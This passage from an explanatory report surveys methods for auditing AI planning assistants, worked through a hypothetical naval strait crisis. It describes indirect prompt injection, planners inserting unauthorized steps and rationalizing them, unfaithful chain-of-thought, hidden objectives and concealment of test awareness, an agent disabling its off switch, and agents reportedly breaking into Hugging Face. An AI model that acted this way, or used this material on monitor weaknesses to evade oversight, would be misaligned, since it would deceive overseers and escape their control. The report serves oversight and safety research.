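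Reading such a hierarchy upward reveals steps that serve no purpose, but it is much less useful for finding unauthorized ones. For example, an escort connects to "convoys pass safely" and then to "the strait stays open." A boycott connects to "the rival's costs rise," then to "the rival stops the harassment," and then to the same goal. Both chains are complete, but the staff has authority for only one of them.

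In *Rationale in Planning* (1998), Stephen Polyak and Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh took a broader view of the reasons behind a plan, distinguishing causality, dependencies and decisions. A causal link explains what a step makes possible later in the plan. Dependencies connect a step to the things it relies on, so that planners know what to reconsider when one of them changes. A record of decisions preserves the options planners considered and their reasons for choosing among them. If the port unions elected hostile leaders, the dependency record would show that the boycott had lost a condition it relied on, and the decision record would show which options the planner had rejected when choosing the boycott.

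The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general vocabulary for such records, in 2013. She, Liang and Kang (2026) summarize it in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*. Entities are things such as documents and data, activities are processes that use or produce entities, and agents are the people or systems responsible for activities. In the strait case, the tasking order and each draft are entities, a run of the planner is an activity, and the model and the staff are agents. PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another. That link shows who delegated the work but not whether they had the authority to do so, so an overseer has to add that information to the graph separately.

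### Recording the reasoning at each step

Ordinary software logs show what an AI agent did and leave a reader to guess why. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose that the agent fill in fixed fields for its reasons while it works. They write the record for step *k* as

*R*ₖ = (*I*ₖ, *O*ₖ, *N*ₖ, *P*ₖ)

*I*ₖ is the intent, or why the agent chose the action. *O*ₖ is the observation, or what the agent concluded from the result. *N*ₖ is the inference, or how that conclusion changes the agent's strategy. *P*ₖ is the version of the plan in force at the time.

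Their example is an agent that investigates a database failure at a company. At step 2, the agent intends to find out which machine is failing. It observes that the third machine is not accepting connections, which explains the complaints, and infers that it should examine that machine closely. It therefore writes a second version of its plan, recording which version this replaces, the reason for the change, and step 2 as the trigger. The final diagnosis lists the steps that support it and the explanations the agent ruled out.

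The record also includes the permissions the agent received and the chain of authority, which in this case runs from an automatic alarm to the on-call team to the agent. Another field lists only the passages the agent retrieved, not all those it could have searched.

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct an agent's reasons for acting afterwards. Two agents might run the same check on the same machine and leave identical logs, even though one was working through a list and the other was responding to an error message. Likewise, an auditor can't tell why a planner recommended raising insurance premiums from the recommendation alone.

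The revision trigger would be particularly useful in the strait case. Suppose version 2 relies on escorts alone, and version 3 adds the boycott after the planner learns that only four escorts are available. That sequence would suggest that the planner is pursuing its stated goal too aggressively.

Vispute and Kadam report no measured results for the method. They plan an evaluation in which experts would rate the stated intent of 50 sampled steps. For storage, they give only a rough estimate of 25 to 130 kilobytes for a ten-step investigation.

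### Justification proofs

A different design has the surrounding software, not the agent, compile the case for each action. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, call the result a justification proof. It is a structured file that reviewers can examine, not a proof in the mathematical sense, and it contains none of the agent's reasoning. It has five fields:

*JP* = (*M*, *S*, Π, *R*, *B*)

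He and Yu designed the file for changes to cloud computing systems, such as shutting down a server. The table shows the file filled in for a patrol in the strait.

| Field | Content | Entry for a patrol |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | The proposed action | Two ships patrol the northern lane |
| *S* | The relevant facts at the time of the decision | Ships available, fishing season open, no talks under way |
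| Π | The rules applied, with their versions | Tasking order, clause on patrols |
| *R* | The risk and the approval it requires | Moderate; operations officer and legal adviser |
| *B* | The most that an approval can permit | Patrol only, northern lane only, days 4 to 6, check for fishing boats first |

The last field has four parts of its own: the action, the resource it affects, the period and any obligations. Several evaluators examine the same file independently. The prototype has seven, including policy checkers, a simulator and a link to a human reviewer. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, while a high-risk action needs four from at least three. The software then issues a temporary credential, *EI*, which must satisfy

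Scope(*EI*) ⪯ *B*

The symbol ⪯ means "no broader than" in each of the four parts. Permission for a patrol on day 5 therefore cannot cover one on day 7.

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked or escalated all 2,400, whereas a simpler check against written policy let 336 through. Auditors could reconstruct the authorization behind 9,991 requests from the full record, compared with 2,300 from standard logs. Using several evaluators also helped, since a single evaluator would have let 61 requests proceed in 200 cases with malformed evaluator output.

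The perfect score shows that the software enforced its rules against the kinds of failure its designers anticipated. As He and Yu acknowledge, it does not show that the rules were right, and evaluators that share a faulty data source could all approve the same mistake.

A military staff would also need to add a sixth field for the objective, which none of the five gives. The staff could confirm from the existing file that a patrol is authorized without learning that it protects nothing.

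### Checking where each part of a step came from

AI planning assistants read reports, emails and web pages, and an outsider can plant instructions in these sources. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. A rival, a lobby group or an ally with its own agenda could use it to add a measure to a plan, and the assistant might then present the measure as its own idea.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trusted material, *K*, which comes from the user and whoever set up the system, from external material, *G*, which is everything the agent reads while it works. An action is admissible if *K* permits its operation and target, and if *K* or *G* supports its details.

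In the strait case, the operation "patrol" and the target area must come from the tasking order, while the hour when the rival's boats usually appear may come from an intelligence report. A boycott that the planner found on a shipping website would fail this check because neither the operation nor its target came from the tasking order.

PROVISO is a trained model and does not apply this rule mechanically. It labels each piece of text by source, compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing, and selects the one it predicts will turn out better. On a benchmark of unsafe tool calls, it missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 99.1 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for the best competing method. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, 0.28% of attempts succeeded.

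Yan and colleagues trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark on examples with known outcomes and did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it. Few staffs will have a large collection of plans that experts have marked as authorized or unauthorized. PROVISO's score also doesn't identify a clause that an overseer could cite when refusing a step.

An explicit comparison is easier to audit. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a system in which one model receives only the user's request and a list of tools. From these it builds an authorization graph, which sets out the expected sequence of actions and the permitted source for each important value. Planted text cannot influence this graph because the model reads no outside material while building it. Another model builds a graph of what the agent actually did, and a checker compares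 the two.

For example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a planted flight code. The agent uses the correct booking tool but enters the planted code. The checker looks for the code in the flight search results, does not find it, and blocks the booking.

AuthGraph cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 40% to 1% with GPT-4o, now an old model. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79% to 76%. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on where values came from, 18% of attacks succeeded, so a list of permitted tools would have missed many of the attacks.

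The method does not catch a false value if an attacker corrupts the approved source itself. Wang and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only the agent's text, and many planners produce only text. Staff would have to turn each step of a draft plan into a structured record before they could make the same comparison.

### The audit as a procedure on a graph

An overseer can put all these records into one graph. Its nodes are steps, objectives, evidence, assumptions, proposers, clauses that grant authority, and approvals. Its links show which objective a step serves, which evidence and assumptions it depends on, who proposed it, which clause covers it, and which version introduced it. Following AuthGraph's example, someone should enter the objectives and clauses from the tasking order before reading the planner's draft.

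The audit then consists of four queries:

1. Find steps with no objective. From each step, follow the "serves" links upward and flag the step if they do not reach an objective in the tasking order. Compare the dates and targets too, since a step that takes effect after the objective expires cannot serve it.
2. Find steps with no authority. Flag every step without a link to a clause in force. A link to a report, or to a person who cannot grant the authority, does not count.
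3. Find authorities stretched beyond their text. Compare each step *s* with the clause *c* that it cites, and flag it unless Scope(*s*) ⪯ *B*(*c*). The actor, action, target, dates and conditions must all fit.
4. Find steps added after approval. If *V* is the set of steps in the current version and *V*₀ is the set in the approved version, flag everything in *V* ∖ *V*₀. An edited step counts as a new one.

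Testers can try the authority checks on deliberately weak citations. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses a useful set in its experiments: an unsigned claim, a claim in official-sounding language, a message that identifies its source without authorizing anything, a record that is out of date or concerns something else, and a properly formatted record that confers no authority. A naval version might include last month's tasking order, or an email from a real admiral who commands a different fleet.

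Delegation complicates the third query, because authority must not grow as it passes from a commander to a staff, a planner and other AI agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines the last agent's authority as the intersection of the permissions along the chain, without any that have expired:

*C*ₑ = *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

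Here *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the permissions at each link, and *C*ₑ is the authority that remains. Tallam's software narrowed permissions correctly in every trial, but he leaves a full test with live agents to later work.

### The four queries on the strait plan

Suppose an admiral approved version 2 of the strait plan without an audit. It contained the three permitted measures and two others, the insurance step and the supplied news stories. The planner left the authority field empty for the insurance step and cited the clause on messages through the foreign ministry for the news stories. Version 3 then added an extra patrol on day 20 and a dockworkers' boycott from day 10 to day 60. The planner cited an ally's report in favor of a boycott as the authority for that step.

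| Step in version 3 | No objective | No authority | Authority stretched | Added after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts, original patrols, ministry messages | | | | |
| Insurers raise premiums | | Flagged | | |
| Journalists run supplied stories | | | Flagged | |
| Boycott, days 10 to 30 | | Flagged | | Flagged |
| Boycott, days 31 to 60 | Flagged | Flagged | | Flagged |
| Extra patrol on day 20 | | | | Flagged |

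The search for missing objectives catches only the second half of the boycott, which falls outside the 30 days, because every other step could plausibly help keep the strait open. The extra patrol is within the mandate and is flagged only because the admiral has not seen it, so an officer could clear it quickly.

The search for missing authority doesn't flag the news stories, because the planner cited a real clause for them. Somebody has to read the clause and notice that it covers messages from a ministry to a government and doesn't mention journalists. If a planner attached some citation to every step, the search would find nothing, and auditors would have to rely entirely on comparing each step with the text it cites, which is the hardest part to automate.

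The audit also misses combinations of steps, such as the convoy schedule that closes the channel, because each query covers only one step. Tallam treats sequences of individually permitted actions as a central risk and proposes rules that depend on what an agent has already done. An overseer could use the graph to add up everything that relies on the same clause and compare the total with a shared limit.

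### How accurate such checks have been

None of these research teams tested military plans. The closest measurements come from ProvenanceGuard, which She et al. built to check an office or household agent's actions before they run. It uses a language model to check whether the chosen tool suits the current subtask, whether the action's details come from the request or from earlier results, and whether the request allows any other reasonable action. If the request does allow another, the agent has to ask the user. The same check would help with a mandate to "shape" a situation, since the planner would have to ask the staff what they meant instead of choosing a meaning itself.

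She and her colleagues compared the system with asking a model whether an action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models. On a set of mostly vague requests, the system missed 2.1% of misaligned cases, compared with 44.3% when a model was just asked. On ordinary office tasks, it missed 18.7% instead of 32.4%, and interrupted 13.0% of successful tasks instead of 31.2%.

Stronger models gained less in detection from ProvenanceGuard. With GPT-5, the simple question missed only 2.3% of the misaligned office cases, compared with 7.4% for ProvenanceGuard, but it interrupted 45.2% of the successful tasks, compared with 13.2% for ProvenanceGuard. Staff who receive alarms on nearly half their sound plans will soon stop reading the alarms, so ProvenanceGuard may still be the better choice.

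Some evidence also supports running the queries separately. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, gave different model judges different questions about an agent's goal, plan and actions. Together the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that human experts had marked in a set of research tasks, whereas a single judge with one general prompt found at most 154. Those were mostly errors of competence, and an unauthorized step can be competent, so the result is only weak evidence of how many such steps separate judges would catch.

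### When the planner writes its own record

The main weakness of provenance is that a planner can supply a tidy justification for anything. It could enter "reduces harassment of merchant ships" as the objective of every boycott and add a sensible assumption and a relevant report. ProvenanceGuard has this weakness because it relies on the agent's own account of its current subtask, so each action can match the plan even if the plan was wrong from the start. Vispute and Kadam warn that agents may rationalize their choices afterwards or fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases.

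Vispute and Kadam propose logging the agent's behavior from outside. One program copies every message between the agent and its tools, another records its commands, and a third watches for changes to files. The agent cannot alter these logs. Afterwards, software compares them with the agent's own account and calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how well they agree. In their example, an agent reports a search of the Montreal region when its request went to Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published scores from real use.

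| Entry in the record | Independent source |
|---|---|
| Objectives and clauses of authority | Staff, from the tasking order |
| Approvals, versions and times | Document system |
| Documents retrieved and tools used | Logs outside the planner's control |
| Who first proposed a step | Partly, by searching officers' comments and retrieved documents |
| Intent, assumptions and inferences | None |

Such logs contain less about a planner than about an agent that operates software, because a model can produce the idea of a boycott from its training alone, without opening a document or using a tool. The logs can still show that a citation is false, if the planner cites a port report it never received, or that an idea probably came from the model, if no officer or document mentioned dockworkers. They cannot show whether the planner's stated intent is truthful, because testing that requires experiments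 on the model itself.

The planner also writes the description of each step, so it can still disguise a boycott. The boundary field from He and Yu offers some protection, because an approval covers only the action, target and dates in the file. Approval for a meeting with port officials on day 12 would not cover a request to refuse cargo. The temporary credential enforces that limit for actions that run through software. But an officer can telephone a union without a credential, so the written order has to state the limit as well as the task.

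## Whether the planner's stated reasons can be trusted

Suppose the planner explains the insurance step in the strait plan by writing that higher premiums will persuade the rival to stop harassing convoys. No log can confirm that this reason produced the recommendation. The recommendation came from vast numbers of arithmetic operations inside the model. The stated reason is more text from the same model, and it may match that computation closely, partly or not at all.

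Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and monitorable if a human or machine reader can use it to detect a particular behavior. An auditor looking for a hidden goal needs to know how faithful and how monitorable the reasoning is. A planner that aimed to damage the rival's trade would state that aim somewhere in its reasoning if the reasoning were faithful, but otherwise it could write only about convoys and still reach the insurance step.

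Most overseers see text that is at least a step removed from the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning, a summary released by the provider in place of that reasoning, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can remove doubts and changes of mind, or add coherence that the original lacked. The "intended effect" field in the strait record belongs to the last level.

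### Why the reasoning and the computation can differ

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer immediately and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing out its reasoning allows, although the words do not describe that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

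Researchers detect after-the-fact justification by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They test whether a model depends on its written steps by altering the steps and seeing whether its performance falls. They check for hidden information by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. No leading developer publishes results for all three tests.

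After-the-fact justification is the most likely of these explanations for the insurance step. A model trained on many accounts of maritime disputes might propose higher premiums because it learned that pattern in training, and only then generate a sensible reason. The stated reason would then be false even though the model had no hidden goal.

### Experiments with planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When the hint moved a model to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

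Chua and Evans (2025) ran a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found a disclosure rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Models that reason before answering therefore seem to disclose more than older chatbots did. But DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the other test, which suggests that the figure depends heavily on the choice of hints and the scoring.

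Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If planners behave similarly, they are least likely to disclose the influences that made a plan look better, including any benefit outside their mandate.

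Models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a bias in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found cases where models gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each answer with a different argument.

One could object that most of these questions were too easy. A model that knows the answer before it starts writing does not need its reasoning, so errors in the reasoning are weak evidence about harder work such as planning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one task, the model had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about a patient. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first.

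They then deleted one fact from the description, generated up to 2,000 answers for each version, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *p*₁ is the rate with the fact and *p*₀ is the rate without it. If *p*₁ is larger, *R* is the minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either fact.

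These were small models, with at most 31 billion parameters, doing harmless tasks. The method also measures influence across many answers and cannot identify which individual answers the fact changed. Still, the results show that a model can depend on its reasoning to reach an answer and yet leave out something that affected the answer.

### How much a reader can learn from the reasoning

Even unfaithful reasoning can help a monitor work out what a model did. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a monitor model read another model's work and tried to answer questions about it, such as whether the model had relied on a hint or cheated on a coding task. Across 13 evaluations, most leading models were fairly monitorable. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally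 made models easier to monitor.

Follow-up questions also helped, including blunt ones such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying. An overseer who questions a planner about the insurance step should therefore ask the vendor for that reasoning too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Much of the decline comes from Astra's shorter, sometimes empty reasoning, and most of the gap closes when Astra writes more. The gap remains in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on patients' opinions in health questions. In those tests, a change OpenAI made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning.

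In the patient-opinion test, however, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. Auditors should read both the explanation and the reasoning, because either may mention an influence that the other omits.

Other developers report similar concerns. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, although its reasoning is still legible and informative. GenAI.mil relies on chatbots from OpenAI and Google, so a staff should ask for these measurements each time a vendor replaces a model.

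### For and against relying on written reasoning

A planner that only drafts documents takes few observable actions, so its reasoning may be the best evidence available without examining the model's internals. Reasoning also comes before the plan, which gives a monitor time to raise an alarm. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

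Bürger and colleagues suggest monitoring should work best when a task requires sustained thought about what the monitor is looking for. Timing a boycott to the convoy schedule in a dozen ports might require that much thought. The insurance step probably doesn't, because a model can propose it in one sentence. Long, covert schemes may therefore be easier to detect from the model's reasoning than a single well-chosen suggestion.

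A monitor can also misjudge reasoning that it can read in full. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade analyses of computer code as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, the jury agreed with human graders in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them in 53%. Across three models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A monitor could likewise accept a fluent argument about insurance premiums that a shipping lawyer would reject.

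Training can also make the reasoning less useful. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalize certain content in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out without changing what it does. A staff that sends every suspicious passage back to its vendor as training material could lose its best source of warnings. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) endorses the view of Korbak and colleagues that monitorable reasoning is an excellent tool but exists through good fortune.

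Overall, the evidence supports using the planner's written reasoning to raise suspicion but not to dismiss it. If the planner writes that the strait is a good opportunity to damage the rival's trade, the staff has a strong reason to investigate. But the staff learns little from reasoning that is only about convoys, especially if it is short.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden goals by giving them a model whose hidden goal the researchers already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems that developers use during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the goal. Three found it by searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and prompting it in unusual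 ways. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

That game used one model, and nobody can repeat it with the same people once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator and built 56 target models. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviors into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two methods of training the model not to confess. Half the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behavior. One of the behaviors is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is very close to what an overseer of a planning assistant would worry about.

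The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about its secret, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied document openings, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

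Success also depended on how the target had learned its secret. Among models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An overseer rarely knows how a planner would have acquired a hidden goal, so an audit that finds nothing is only modestly reassuring.

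Some hidden behaviors appear only with certain users. One target model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this without a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, which produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic. With that tool, it found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession. Auditors of a planner should vary the user as well as the scenario, in case the planner favors one command or ally.

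Neither the target nor the investigator in *AuditBench* was among the strongest models of late 2026, and a behavior that researchers deliberately add may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Even so, the method suits a defense ministry, which could commission a planner with a hidden preference for damaging the rival's trade, mix it in with ordinary copies and count how often its own auditors identify it. The ministry could also require vendors to give auditors access to training data and internal activity, because the team that failed in 2025 was the one that lacked this access.

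### Translating internal activity into text

A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to translate them. One copy turns an activation into a description in ordinary language. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original:

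activation → description → reconstructed activation

This method gives auditors evidence that does not depend on what the planner writes. If activations at the insurance step repeatedly produced descriptions of long-term damage to the rival's economy, an auditor would have a lead that the plan does not contain. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the share at 26% of the transcripts from one coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

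The translations can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a translation directly, because nobody knows independently what an activation means. The reconstruction is only an indirect check, and the training does not explicitly reward accurate translations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. AI investigators found a planted goal more often with their tool than with the alternatives, but Dubach puts the success rate at only 12% to 15%.

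By December 2026, Anthropic was running monitors based on similar tools on its models in everyday use. Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An overseer could reasonably use a translation to choose which steps to investigate, but should not accuse or clear a planner on that basis. Most staffs would also need the vendor to run the tool, because a chatbot's users cannot see its activations.

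### Removing one benefit from the plan

An overseer without access to the model's internals can test the planner's stated reasons by changing the problem. The insurance step is unauthorized whatever the planner's reason for it, but the right remedy depends on that reason.

The method of Bürger and colleagues adapts well to planning. The planner's stated reason is that higher premiums will put pressure on the rival's government. The auditor suspects that the planner also values damage to the rival's trade, which is outside its mandate. Two altered scenarios separate these benefits. In one, the government has shown that it will ignore its shipowners' losses, so higher premiums hurt trade but create no pressure. In the other, the rival's treasury reimburses shipowners for every increase, so the government bears the cost but trade continues as before.

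| Altered scenario | If the step mostly disappears | If the step stays |
|---|---|---|
| Trade suffers, but the government feels no pressure | The stated reason probably mattered | Something else supports the step, perhaps habit or a hidden goal |
| The government feels pressure, but trade does not suffer | Damage to trade probably mattered | These runs give no sign that damage to trade mattered |

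Suppose the planner recommends the insurance step in 80 of 100 runs of the original scenario, and in 20 of 100 when the treasury reimburses shipowners. Then *R* = (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75, so at least three quarters of the original recommendations depended on damage to trade. If the planner mentioned damage to trade as a benefit in only four of the 80 plans, its stated reasons were seriously incomplete.

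This would not yet prove a hidden goal. A planner that is only pushing its assigned goal too hard might consider lost trade the most effective form of pressure and drop the step because reimbursement weakens that pressure. But such a planner has no reason to raise premiums in the other scenario, where the government will ignore them. If the planner keeps the step in that scenario and drops it when trade is safe, a hidden goal becomes much more likely.

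The altered scenarios need to state each change explicitly. If the auditor deletes a sentence about trade, the planner may still assume from general knowledge that higher premiums reduce trade. A control scenario with an irrelevant change of similar length shows how much the recommendation varies with wording alone. Repeating the test in several crises guards against results peculiar to one scenario. With 100 runs of each version, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

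The test can also miss a real influence. If pressure and damage to trade would each justify the step alone, removing only one won't change the recommendation, so the auditor should add a scenario that removes both. If the planner still recommends higher premiums, it may be repeating a familiar list of ways to pressure a maritime state.

### Asking independent copies to justify each step

The staff can also give several fresh sessions of the same model the situation, the mandate and the insurance step, but not the original explanation, and ask each session what the step is for, what evidence supports it and whether the plan would work without it. If one answer is that the step puts pressure on the government, another that it compensates insurers for risk and a third that it protects neutral ships, the explanation in the plan is probably one of many that the model could have attached to the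 step.

Agreement between copies of the planner is harder to interpret than disagreement. The copies share the same training, so they may share a habit, a mistake or a hidden goal that leads them all to give the same acceptable reason. A model from another developer gives a more independent opinion, but it took no part in the original decision and can judge only whether the reason is plausible.

In a variation, the auditor asks half the copies why the plan should include the insurers and the other half why it should leave them out. If both groups argue with equal confidence, the planner's explanations are weak evidence of its own preference.

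### Comparing reasons before and after approval

A planner might give a modest reason for a step while seeking approval, then describe a broader purpose when asked to carry it out. To check for this, the staff saves the original explanation, tells the planner in a simulated exercise that the admiral has approved the plan, and asks for detailed instructions with reasons. The staff then compares the target, duration, intended effect and stopping point in the two versions.

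For the insurance step, the original version might aim to reduce harassment within 30 days and end when convoys pass safely. If the version after approval keeps premiums high for a year, or extends them to ships that never enter the strait, the purpose has changed without the admiral's approval. Because models vary their wording between runs, the staff should also tell some copies that the admiral rejected the step and others that he has not decided. If a broader purpose appears repeatedly after approval and rarely otherwise, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

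When a planner's explanation changes, the planner may only be responding to a request for more detail or matching the enthusiasm of a user who seems to like the idea. An explanation that stays the same could still be false.

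## Measuring a plan's side effects on economic, informational and social life

An overseer can also estimate a plan's effects without considering the planner's reasons. Higher insurance premiums hurt shipowners in the same way whether the planner was thinking about convoys or the rival's trade.

An impact measure is a number for how much a plan changes the world compared with a baseline, such as doing nothing. If the draft for the strait would greatly change the insurance market or the press, the overseer has a reason to look for an off-mandate step. The overseer can also use the number to find permitted steps that together have an unpermitted effect, like the convoys that close the channel. It cannot replace checking whether each step is authorized, because one email to a journalist may change almost nothing and still be off-mandate.

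### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea a general form while thinking about AI systems much more powerful than any that existed. They feared that such a system might filter spam by shutting down the internet. Nobody could list every side effect to forbid, so they subtracted a general penalty from the system's goal:

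*U* = *u* − *λR*

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes an AI that maximizes *u* − *λR*, where *u* is how well the system achieves its goal, *R* is the size of its impact, and *λ* sets how much that impact counts. The baseline is the world in which the AI never switched on. To measure *R*, the paper suggests describing the world with millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that seized power would probably disturb some of them.

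The paper was purely theoretical, but the problem it identified with choosing the weight remains important. A designer could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But one small reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

### Relative reachability

At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a measure that software could calculate, at least in small simulated worlds made of squares. It is based on the situations an agent can still bring about. Once the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. The formula is

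*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The current situation is *s*, the baseline is *s*′, and |*S*| is the number of possible situations. *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to situation *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula averages the losses in reachability and ignores any gains.

In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one left it movable. An older measure was based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline exactly. The agent couldn't do that after either push, so both routes received the maximum penalty and it took the shorter one. Under relative reachability, the penalty was larger for leaving the box in the corner because that put more situations out of reach, so the agent took the longer route.

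### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces situations with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one, and penalized it for changing its ability to achieve them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

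*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

where *R* is its reward for the main task. The scale is usually the sum of all the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which keeps the penalty comparable from one situation to another.

The auxiliary goals can be random, and in these small worlds five were enough to stop the agent from causing a side effect that nobody had described to it. Turner and colleagues explain that an action such as breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers had in mind.

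Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. When Turner and colleagues tested a version that penalized only losses, the agent did disable the switch.

A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. For example, successful escorts should make it easier for merchant ships to get insurance, and AUP would count that as impact. A staff could reasonably penalize only losses in insurance access, but penalize both gains and losses in a score such as its own influence over the press, where a gain is the greater worry.

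### What to compare the plan with

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting situation, the customer's meal counts as a change, although the agent did not cause it. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility preservation (AUP) with this baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent that change.

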